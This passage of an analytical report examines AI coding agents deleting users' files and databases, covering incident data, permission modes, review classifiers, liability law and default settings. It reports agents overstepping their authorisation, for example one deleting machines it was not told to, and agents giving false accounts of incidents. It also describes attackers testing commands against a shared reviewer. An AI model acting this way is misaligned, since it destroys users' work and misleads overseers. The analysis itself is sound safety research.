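The users' reports are weaker evidence. Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done such a thing to him, but if a model deletes a database once in 10,000 sessions, nearly everyone who uses it could say the same about it. Сизов (2026) cautions in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that a few users' claims are not statistically reliable proof that the model alone is at fault.

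The same problem affects a before-and-after comparison in the March thread. The user who lost 370 GB had worked on the same project with GPT-5.3 Codex the day before without trouble, and the deletion came after a switch to GPT-5.4. But the user suspected the Windows app, because they had sometimes used full access in code editors without losing files. Another person in the thread reported that GPT-5.3 Codex, the older model, had wiped a whole drive.

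A rise in the number of reports could also have causes other than the model. A popular release brings more sessions, which produce more deletions even if the rate per session stays the same. It may also attract people who have never used an agent before. Publicity can also prompt reports. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database, and some of those readers may have described losses they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

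The comparison group, Auto-review, was also changing. Vaughan reports that on 13 July OpenAI reversed an update that had altered the reviewer's policy and behaviour. Differences between Full Access and Auto-review across those weeks could therefore come from changes in the reviewer as well as from the new model.

Sometimes the model changes within a session. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss in August in which Anthropic's safety software automatically switched the session to Opus 4.8 before a clash between variables led to the deletion. Anyone counting incidents by model would have to record which model issued the command, since the user may have selected a different one. The case also suggests that confusion over variables is not limited to OpenAI's models.

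### What 290 public reports have in common

Zhong and colleagues compiled the broadest collection of such reports. It covers February 2024 to March 2026, so it ends before the July deletions. They gathered 205 reports from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28. Eight other products account for the remaining 35.

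Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Of the rest, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it had any effect. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

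They allowed each report to have several causes:

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 | Most common form |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | :--- |
| The model | 168 | 58% | An action that did not match the user's intent (130) |
| The software around the model | 218 | 75% | A guardrail that failed (147) |
| The user's review | 105 | 36% | Auto-approval (80) |

The three counts add up to 491, or about 1.7 causes per report. If a model runs `rm` on the wrong folder, the software has no rule against it, and the user has turned approvals off, that one deletion is counted in all three rows. The percentages therefore can't be read as the model's, software's and user's shares of responsibility.

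The mix of sources probably inflates the share for software. Developers file GitHub issues to report product defects, so they have a reason to describe what the product should have prevented. The 83 flaws without demonstrated impact may also inflate the share, since many such complaints would concern a guardrail.

Requiring approval would have done little to prevent some incidents. Zhong and colleagues attribute 31 reports to uninformative prompts. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In other cases, the model had the right aim but got the command wrong. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped `~` is shorthand for that directory. A careful user might have caught this error, but the command would have looked very much like the correct one.

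Harm reached beyond the project in 42% of the reports, and those are the cases in which a sandbox would have helped most.

### Why 28% and 25% cannot be compared

Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Someone who combined these figures using the formula for relative rates would calculate that a permissive session is only 1.14 times as likely as another session to produce a report, and might conclude that permissive modes are barely more dangerous than others.

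That calculation requires both percentages to describe the same population, and they do not. Two thirds of the 290 reports concern products other than Claude Code. The study stops in March 2026, while Anthropic published its figure in August. Some reports also describe vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated in tests, rather than ordinary sessions that went wrong.

The result depends heavily on which reports are counted. If all 80 auto-approval cases were among the 158 confirmed incidents, the share would be 51% and the relative rate about three. Counting only Claude Code incidents could raise or lower the result.

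The numerator and denominator also measure different things. Zhong and colleagues counted auto-approval where it contributed to the problem, while Anthropic counted sessions by their starting mode, whatever happened in them. A permissive session in which asking for approval would have made no difference counts toward Anthropic's 25% but might not be among the 80. When a reporter did not mention the mode, the researchers may have been unable to identify auto-approval as a cause.

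A usable comparison would need both the share of Claude Code incidents that began in bypass mode and the share of all Claude Code sessions that began in that mode, for the same months and kinds of session. Public reports don't reliably provide either figure.

### What incident databases record

The July entries in two of the main incident databases have no field for the permission mode in which a deletion occurred.

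The AI Incident Database entries for Shumer's and Lemos's cases both list the date, the alleged developer and deployer, the parties harmed, the AI systems involved and the number of news reports. The description of Shumer's case mentions Codex's "high-autonomy Ultra mode" but not Full Access, and the Lemos entry gives no permission mode. Both entries list the same four news articles, so a researcher who checked them for the missing details would find little independent testimony.

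The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. It combines the July cases into one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. AI-generated labels list the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the severity and the system's task. The task is labelled "content generation", which poorly describes an agent that runs commands. The entry's explanation attributes the harm to the model malfunctioning and misreading instructions and permissions, and doesn't mention Full Access.

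The losses of Shumer and Lemos are two incidents in one database and part of a single incident in the other. These counts help researchers find cases to study. They can't be used to calculate an incident rate for any permission mode, because the counts include neither the mode nor the amount of use.

Reports on OpenAI's GitHub issue tracker contain more technical detail. In November 2026, lasertiger reported damage costing more than $10,000 in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. The report begins with answers about the Codex version, subscription, model, platform and terminal. OpenAI could use such answers to look for a faulty version or model. To compare permission modes, it would also need to know which mode was active when the damaging command ran.

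### Who reports a deletion, and who never notices

Every source of public reports depends on somebody noticing a loss and deciding to write about it. Both steps probably differ between modes.

Large losses are the most likely to become public. A deletion that spreads across a whole disk can take weeks to recover from. One user in the March thread expected data recovery to take 18 days of continuous running. Full Access makes such deletions possible, so its incidents are more likely to become public even if smaller ones are just as common in other modes.

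Suppose Full Access and the other modes combined have equal use and 100 deletions each, so their deletion rates are the same. If users publicly report 10% of the deletions in Full Access and 1% of those in the other modes, there will be ten reports from Full Access and one from the others. Full Access then accounts for 91% of the reports, and anyone who treated them as a fair sample would conclude that its deletion rate was ten times as high. Even at the same deletion rate, Full Access might cause more total harm because its deletions are larger.

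Precautions reduce reporting. Someone who runs a permissive agent in a disposable container may just replace the container after a deletion and not think it worth reporting. Public reports therefore overrepresent permissive users who had something to lose. Backups affect reporting less than one might expect. Kudish had backups and still posted about his loss, as did a March user who spent about six hours restoring files.

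Self-blame may also discourage users from reporting incidents. The user who lost 700 GB in March called the loss "partially my fault" because they had granted full access. People who approved a destructive command themselves might be even more reluctant to admit it, which would leave some failures of manual approval unreported. No survey in this literature measures that reluctance.

A severe deletion can also destroy the evidence of how it happened. OpenAI staff asked the user who lost 370 GB for logs, and asked whether the deletion commands had required approval. The user could not supply further technical details from the app because the deletion had removed the app's chat history and possibly its logs. For the worst losses, reports of the permission mode may therefore rely on the user's memory.

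In incidents where Zhong and colleagues could determine the user's awareness, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in which users remained unaware, which typically involved an agent silently leaking passwords or keys. These figures must understate how often users remain unaware, because a user who never discovers a leak cannot report it.

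The agent's own account of an incident is little help. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what happened.

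## Who bears the blame and the loss

When an agent deletes its user's files, the user usually bears the loss, because the developer has warned about the risk and its contract excludes or caps most claims. New European product liability rules override such contracts for some private losses, but they do not cover company data. A developer that blames the user for a deletion may also leave it out of its safety statistics.

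### Warnings and terms of service

A user can start Claude Code without permission checks by adding the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The first interactive session in this mode opens a dialog where the user must accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked, and Claude Code exits if the user declines. Once the user accepts, Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

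Claude Code does not show that dialog in unattended runs. An organisation can also save the acceptance in the settings it manages for its staff, so an employee could run the agent unchecked without seeing the dialog or accepting anything.

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, repeats the company's advice to skip permissions only in isolated environments and recommends isolation for auto mode too. Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. Someone who loses files on an ordinary laptop may therefore have gone against the March advice just by keeping the default settings.

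In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released with the model on 9 July, OpenAI wrote that it was "important for users to supervise the agent's work", particularly over long tasks. It based this advice on a test it ran before the release. OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions by its own staff, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, and used a monitoring model to grade the results. Sol did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI added that the absolute rates were low.

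An example from OpenAI's internal use shows the limits of supervision. A user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, but some unsaved work may already have been lost.

The contracts put more of the burden on users than the warnings do. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual plans such as Pro, call what the service does on a user's behalf "Actions", including manipulating software and processing data. Users are responsible for all Actions and acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended". Separate commercial terms apply to companies that use Anthropic's API.

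OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of "dots and related agentic features" responsible for the actions these features take and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The section on these features does not name Codex, and the clause that does deals only with third-party licences, so it is unclear whether the duty of oversight applies to Codex.

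For most people outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude damages for loss of data whether or not Codex falls under that section. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* treat consumers better than businesses:

| Terms | Losses the developer excludes, where the law allows | Cap on any remaining claim | Who covers claims by other people |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic, individual plans | All damages, including direct and foreseeable ones | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user |
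| OpenAI, outside Europe | Indirect damages and loss of data | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user, if a business |
| OpenAI, European consumers | Unforeseeable losses that OpenAI did not cause by breaching the terms | None | No such clause |
| OpenAI, European business use | Indirect damages and loss of data | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user, if a business |

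Suppose a subscriber outside Europe has paid $20 a month for a year and loses files that cost $10,000 to replace. Anthropic's terms would cap compensation at $120 and OpenAI's at $240, and the subscriber could get that much only if the exclusions didn't rule out the claim.

A European consumer has a better argument. OpenAI publicly acknowledged in July 2026 that Codex could delete files by mistake. It would struggle to argue that such a loss was unforeseeable for anyone who signed up after that.

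OpenAI's *Service terms* commit the company to covering certain copyright and other intellectual property claims against its business customers, but not if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature. The clause applies only to intellectual property, but a developer could use the same wording to refuse responsibility for other losses in permissive modes, such as deleted files.

Users may not know any of this. Consumers generally don't read terms of service because they are long and confusing (Pandit, 2026). A flag with "dangerously" in its name probably informs more people than those terms do.

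### Is it the user's own fault?

The case for blaming the user starts with the warning. One Slashdot commenter compared giving an agent full access to leaving a toddler alone with industrial chemicals. Another thought it absurd to blame the user if an AI program destroys files in the home folder, because ordinary programs have had access to the whole folder for decades.

The comparison with ordinary programs is only partly right. A text editor runs code that its programmers wrote and tested, while an agent composes new commands as it works, so giving it the same access is riskier. But a user who lets a program access files has not thereby agreed to their deletion. The warning also covered only the general risk that an unchecked agent could do damage, and omitted OpenAI's finding that this model overstepped more often than the last one.

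Permissive users could also have kept the sandbox or chosen a reviewed mode, and someone who turned down both of these safer options has less reason to complain. This argument is stronger for losses later in 2026, when more users had access to a reviewed mode. Anthropic opened auto mode to Team customers as a preview in March 2026 and announced its availability to all users on 10 July, according to an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A Claude Code user who needed to leave an agent running overnight in February had to choose between a list of pre-approved commands and no checks at all, but by December the same user could have used auto mode's reviewer.

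Users also know things that the developer cannot, such as whether `old-results` is rubbish or the only copy of a year's measurements. Backing up those measurements is much less trouble than losing them, and someone without a backup would lose the same files if their disk broke. But an agent with full access can also delete a backup on a drive that is plugged in, and a backup doesn't help if a password leaks. These points justify giving users some blame for the permanent loss of their own files, but much less for other harm.

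Defenders of users can reply that approval prompts wear people down. This is a good excuse for someone who stayed in manual approval and clicked yes to the wrong command, but a weaker one for someone who switched to a permissive mode, because someone tired of prompts can choose a reviewed mode if one is available.

Many commands are also hard to read. This doesn't excuse users who turned off approval prompts, since they never saw the command, but it does affect how much their choice mattered. Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so a typical user who had kept manual approval would probably have approved the destructive command anyway. Turning off a sandbox is different, because a sandbox could have protected a home directory even if nobody read the command. Codex users who chose Full Access gave up both protections, so they bear more blame than users who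 turned off only the prompts.

People who activated a permissive mode by accident cannot be blamed for choosing it. Other cases fall between accident and deliberate choice. Suppose a Claude Code user starts a terminal session with bypass mode available, then switches to plan mode so that the agent will only propose changes. Claude Code instructs the model not to edit, but it does not enforce plan mode's usual blocks in such a session, so almost any edit or command the model attempts runs without a permission prompt. This user enabled bypass mode but had good reason to think it was off.

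None of the arguments for blaming the user apply to third parties. If an agent deletes the customer records in a company's database, those customers did not read a warning, choose a permission mode or decide against a backup. The developer can reply that the company gave the agent access and was in the best position to protect its customers. That is a reason for the company to pay some or all of the compensation, but it does not justify denying compensation to the customers.

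Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that deleting `$HOME` was "not how we want the system to behave", even in Full Access without the sandbox or Auto-review. He offered no compensation in the statement Slashdot quotes. In the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the user who lost 700 GB in March accepted part of the blame for granting full access but also asked OpenAI to add safeguards.

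It is fair to blame that user in part for letting the agent access the whole C: drive, but the user had asked it to delete files only in the project folder.

### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

Madeleine Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

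Manual approval can make the user a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The user appears to be in control because nothing runs without a click, but few people catch a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the term "human in the loop" suggests that human judgement can always overrule the machine, but shared control is more complicated in practice. A developer that answers a complaint with "you approved it" relies on a check that its own research may have shown to be weak.

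The term "moral crumple zone" fits less well when someone removed the check deliberately. That person controlled the mode, the machine and the backups, and it is right to hold them responsible for those decisions. They had no more control than anyone else over the model's next command. In the July deletions, users could decide whether Sol had access to their home directories, but not whether it would confuse one with a temporary folder. It is fair to blame them for exposing the directories, but blaming them for Sol's error as well would put them in a moral crumple zone.

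People using the same permission mode can bear different shares of the blame. Someone who read the warning and ran Full Access on their main laptop bears a real share. An employee whose company set the mode bears much less, and someone who entered it by accident bears almost none for the choice of mode. If a record lists only "Full Access", readers can't tell these cases apart.

People can also blame the model. Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake", and a Slashdot reader objected that this makes a software defect sound like a human error. The phrase may be harmless shorthand, but a model cannot pay compensation, so a user who wants it has to bring a claim against a company.

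### A private home directory under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even if they were not negligent. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must put its rules into national law. The recitals, which help courts interpret the articles, include software supplied through the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, the version that went for signature).

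Suppose that in 2027 a new agent, running in a permissive mode, deletes the home directory of someone who uses the computer only at home. The owner must first show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The court must consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's predictable lapses in concentration. A developer that has published figures showing that a quarter of sessions start without checks would struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable.

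A warning does not settle the case. Under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the court also considers how the developer presented the product, and a mode with "dangerously" in its name may lead the public to expect less safety. The developer could argue that everyone knows an unchecked agent makes mistakes. The owner could answer that nobody expects an agent asked to clean up temporary files to delete everything in the home directory.

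The owner may find the defect easier to prove than ordinary negligence. A court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, though the developer can try to rebut this. The developer must also disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. Disclosure could help an owner whose logs disappeared with their files, if the developer kept its own records of the session.

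Even if the court finds a defect, it can reduce or refuse compensation if the owner was also at fault. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Running an agent in a permissive mode on a laptop against clear advice could also count as negligence. Turning the mode on by accident would be harder to call negligent, especially if the developer's menu made that easy to do.

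The developer cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes the owner under the directive, so a $100 cap would have no effect on this claim.

An owner who wins a claim might still receive little. Under the recitals, compensation for deleted files should include the cost of recovering them, but someone who can restore everything from a backup for free has not necessarily suffered a material loss. Family photographs may be irreplaceable but have no market price, and compensation for that kind of loss depends on national law.

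The directive excludes data that the owner uses for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. Many people who run coding agents keep holiday pictures and client projects in the same home directory, and they could claim for the pictures but not the projects. For physical property, the directive excludes only things used exclusively for work.

#### Agents already on the market

The old directive of 1985 still governs products that went on sale before the new rules, as Claude Code and Codex both did, so the July 2026 deletions fall outside the new directive. It is harder to say whether the new directive will cover next year's deletions, because both agents change constantly.

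Under the directive, an update can legally create a new product if it is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must change or increase the hazard. A new model that deletes more files might meet the second condition. But developers expect to replace their models every few months, so they could argue that they foresaw the change.

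For a product that falls under the new rules, a developer could not escape liability by proving that the defect came from a later update that the developer controlled. Releasing a safer version would not by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

### A company's production database

If the same agent empties a company's production database, the company has no claim under the directive, which allows claims only from natural persons and excludes professional data. The company might still sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law, though the developer's liability exclusions and caps may apply. A freelancer who trades under their own name is a natural person but still couldn't claim under the directive for the loss of professional data.

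If the database belonged to a photo-sharing service and held customers' private pictures, the customers might have a claim. The directive excludes data "used for professional purposes" but does not specify whose purposes count. The pictures were private to the customers but part of the company's business, so a court could decide either way.

If the customers' data qualifies, the company's choice of a permissive mode would not reduce what the developer owes the customers. The directive allows a reduction when the injured person is at fault, but not when a third party is, and the company is a third party to the customers' claim. The same choice could, however, reduce the compensation of a user who sues over their own files.

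The developer could then try to recover the money from the company. The directive leaves national rules on such recovery in place, and its ban on contractual limits to liability covers only claims by the injured person. OpenAI's European terms require business users to cover third-party claims arising from their use of the service. The company could therefore still bear the final loss if it has enough money to pay.

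### The same losses in the United States

American product liability law varies by state. An influential summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a danger should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of it in place.

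A developer could answer that it supplied the safer design, with a sandbox and a reviewed mode, and that the user switched them off. The user would then have to show that the permissive mode itself could reasonably have been safer. Claude Code's home-directory prompt, which stays on by default even in `bypassPermissions`, is some evidence that it could. Such a check barely inconveniences most users of permissive modes, since they rarely want to delete their home directory.

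The alternative design is less obvious for Lemos's database, because the destructive command would have been ordinary on a test database. A developer could require confirmation before any command that empties a table, but this would interrupt a lot of legitimate testing.

The Restatement also supports dividing the loss by fault, and most states do this in some form. Suppose a court values a lost home directory at $10,000 and finds the user 60% responsible for running the agent unchecked with no backup. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, the user would recover $4,000. Many other states give nothing to a claimant who was more than half at fault. A few still bar a negligence claim if the claimant was at fault at all.

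These percentages matter only if the product liability claim can proceed. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law, and they may treat lost data as a purely financial loss, which that law usually does not cover. Courts are also more likely to enforce contractual caps for lost property than for injuries. A user who would otherwise be awarded $4,000 might therefore receive only the $240 allowed under OpenAI's cap, or nothing.

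### How blame changes the count

Judgements about blame can affect which incidents are counted in safety statistics. In its comparison of flagged sessions, Anthropic counted only serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is reasonable, since a user who wants a database deleted has not suffered an accident when the agent deletes it. But the statistics become misleading if a developer treats choosing a permissive mode as asking for whatever the agent then does, or if support staff close a report as user error because the checks were off.

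Legal disputes may not reveal the missing cases. OpenAI's terms outside Europe send most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and arbitration usually produces no public judgment. The EU directive's recitals call for a public database of final judgments, but countries only have to publish those from appeal courts and the highest courts. A dispute over a few hundred euros of data recovery is unlikely to reach those courts.

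Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent causes 100 harmful deletions in a year, 80 of them in a permissive mode. The developer classes those 80 as user error and reports the other 20. The permissive mode then has no recorded incidents, although most of the harmful deletions happened in it.

The next year, the developer persuades all the permissive users to switch to a reviewed mode. The reviewer prevents 60 of the 80 deletions they would otherwise have suffered, so the true total falls from 100 to 40. The developer can't blame users for deletions its own reviewer missed, so it counts all 40. Its reported incidents double from 20 to 40, even though actual deletions fell by 60%.

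## How the default mode changes total harm

A developer decides which permission mode a new session starts in. Most people keep that default, but those who find it annoying switch, sometimes to a mode with no checks. A strict default can therefore cause more total harm than a looser one that people are willing to keep.

### Why people keep a default, and why some leave

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed, which suggests that the opt-in rule lowered agreement. The choice was hypothetical, but Madrian and Shea (2001) found a similar effect with real money in *The Power of Suggestion*. At a large American company, 86% of employees hired under automatic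 enrolment were in the retirement savings plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it began.

Software users seem to behave the same way. In *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (2011), the usability researcher Jared Spool describes asking people to send in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed any settings. Automatic saving was off by default, and the users he interviewed assumed Microsoft had a good reason.

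None of these defaults interrupts anyone, whereas manual approval can interrupt a user dozens of times a day. Even while Manual was the default in Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Ease of switching also affects how many users leave a default mode and which mode they choose instead. A Claude Code user can't enter `bypassPermissions` from a session that started without it enabled, so they have to restart. Switching to auto mode is much easier. According to Anthropic, approval prompts for Bash commands can now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so users see it when they are being interrupted.

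### Which mode each agent starts in

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging those users for the extra tokens used by auto mode's review classifier, so the mode no longer cost them more. Enterprise customers, API users and people using Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change.

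Anthropic extended the default to every plan and provider on 28 September, according to its changelog, for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual.

From 29 September, unattended `claude -p` runs started in auto mode by default if they used another company's cloud platform or had telemetry off. On 16 October Anthropic changed their default back to Manual. With nobody there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance.

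On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations' default changed. The safety figures in the August announcement cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how many dangerous actions auto mode would catch in the other apps.

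Codex still asks for the user's approval by default before acting outside its sandbox. Course slides from UT Austin list `on-request` with `workspace-write` as the default for a new installation. OpenAI says that enabling another mode in the desktop app's settings doesn't select it.

For the other agents, the best comparison is by Zhong and colleagues, who published it in September 2026:

| Agent | Edits inside the project | The agent's own file tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
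| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Codex CLI | Allowed | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On, with the same offer |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks first | Refuses | Optional |

The same comparison lists Claude Code as asking before edits, so it probably predates the August change, and its other rows may also be out of date. Cursor and Codex rely mainly on a sandbox, while Gemini CLI and Copilot rely mainly on the user.

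### Total harm before and after the change

The share of dangerous actions that a product catches is an average over its modes:

share caught = Σ (share of use in mode *m* × catch rate in mode *m*)

Suppose 75% of use is under manual approval, with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, and 25% is in bypass mode, which catches essentially no dangerous actions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions regardless of mode, the overall catch rate is 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%.

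Suppose auto mode becomes the default and 90% of use moves to it, leaving 10% in bypass mode. The 10% is invented, because the only published figure for bypass mode predates the change. If auto mode catches 89%, as it did in the same experiment, the product as a whole catches 80%. If auto mode catches 83%, the rate Anthropic measured in March on its own employees' sessions, the product as a whole catches 75%.

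Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, 898 would get through under the old default and 199 under the new one, a fall of 78%. At the lower catch rate, 253 would get through under the new default, a fall of 72%.

The table shows the share of dangerous actions caught as more people move to bypass mode. The 60% column is close to the rate people achieved in Yan's experiment with everyday actions.

| Share of use in bypass | Manual, 13.6% caught | Manual, 60% caught | Perfect human reviewer | Auto mode, 83% caught | Auto mode, 89% caught |
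| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0% | 14% | 60% | 100% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 12% | 54% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 25% | 10% | 45% | 75% | 62% | 67% |
| 40% | 8% | 36% | 60% | 50% | 53% |

Even users who never missed a dangerous command could catch only the ones they were shown. If more than a fifth of use moved to bypass mode, where users aren't shown commands for approval, a product with perfect human reviewers would catch less than the 80% of dangerous commands that auto mode catches. Under the old default, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in bypass mode.

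The same trade-off applies to how strict a reviewing model should be. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier's fast filter alone caught 93% of dangerous actions, compared with 83% for both stages together, but it interrupted far more ordinary work. If the extra interruptions doubled the bypass share from 10% to 20%, the stricter filter would catch no more dangerous actions overall than the two-stage version would at 10%.

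### Which assumptions carry the result

Most of the gain comes from the difference in catch rates. If everyone under manual approval moved to auto mode and nobody left bypass, the share caught would rise from 10% to 67%. Moving another 15% of use out of bypass adds the remaining 13 points. The result doesn't depend much on the invented 10% figure for remaining bypass use, which matters because the new default doesn't move bypass users automatically. People who saved bypass mode as their default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch, and people who launch it with a flag aren't affected.

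The 13.6% matters much more. With the rates from Yan's experiment, roughly 60% for people and 54% for the reviewing model, the old default catches 45% and the new one 49%. Auto mode then helps only by moving people out of bypass, and it loses its advantage if more than about 17% of use stays in bypass. The large benefit depends on people reviewing as poorly as Anthropic's testers did, after a long run of harmless prompts.

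The starting point is also simplified. Auto mode had been available to all users since July, so some of the 75% was probably in auto mode already. If 20% of all use was in auto mode, the old arrangement caught 25% of dangerous actions instead of 10%. Broad allow rules would lower the share caught, because people can't catch commands that run without a prompt.

Dangerous actions may also be concentrated in bypass mode. Suppose bypass sessions average three times as many dangerous actions as other sessions. The old default then catches only 7% of them overall. If the people who move to auto mode are typical bypass users, the new default catches 71%. But if they do ordinary work, and all the extra danger is in the 10% of use that stays in bypass, it catches 53%. Much of the harm could therefore remain even if a developer persuaded most bypass users to switch.

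The new default can look better than it is when it leads users to give up containers. Someone who built a disposable container to run bypass mode safely might decide that auto mode makes it unnecessary. Suppose again that an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions, each of which would destroy ten hours of work on a laptop or one hour in a container. The user loses 20 hours with bypass mode in the container and 22 hours with auto mode on the laptop, at an 89% catch rate. The catch rate has risen from zero to 89%, but the user is slightly worse off.

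### Objections to a reviewed default

A careful reviewer may lose protection when the default changes from Manual to auto mode. For someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands, two to three times as many would get through in auto mode. Reviewers can switch back with one keypress, but those who were happy with Manual may never have saved it as their personal default, so they would start in auto mode.

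It is unknown how many people this affects, because the 13.6% average could reflect very different distributions of catch rates among users. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in ten might catch 95% while the others catch 5%. In the second case, the new default would lower the share of dangerous commands caught by six percentage points for the careful tenth and raise it by 84 points for everyone else. That would be a good change overall but a bad one for a careful person with access to a live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

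A second objection is that all users share the reviewing model's mistakes. Suppose an attacker gets the same malicious command to 1,000 users' agents. If each user has a 13.6% chance of catching it, about 864 suffer harm. If they all rely on one classifier with an 11% chance of missing this kind of command, the average is 110, but in the extreme case either nobody suffers harm or all 1,000 do. Real classifiers sometimes give different answers on the same action, so the outcome would be less extreme. An attacker can also test commands against the classifier beforehand and use only those it misses, so the 11% average is a poor guide to the risk from such an attacker.

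Sharing a reviewer also has advantages. When Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic improved the classifier for everyone, which it couldn't do if tired users were each reviewing actions themselves. Anthropic now runs the review on its own servers in many sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies any action for which the server gives no verdict, so a failure stops work instead of letting commands through. Frequent failures could still lead frustrated users to switch to bypass mode.

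People may also take more risks when they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But Cohen and Einav found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) that seat belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

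Agent users may respond more strongly than drivers, since auto mode is partly meant to let people leave the agent alone for hours. But in the main example, dangerous attempts would have to rise about 4.5-fold to cancel the benefit, or 3.5-fold at the lower catch rate. A 25% rise, in line with the extra pull requests Anthropic reports, would increase the number getting through from 199 to 249, still far below 898. Risk-taking is a greater concern if auto mode catches only slightly more mistakes than the user. In the version based on Yan's experiment, a rise of about 7% would cancel the benefit.

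The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. On 8 August, he objected that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions include fetching model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the program that fetches the files steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

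His example shows a real limit of review, because a reviewer that judges a command by its text may not know what a downloaded program will do. Restricting what the agent can reach would help even if the reviewer approved the command. This restriction is compatible with a reviewed default, and OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

#### A sandbox that is on by default

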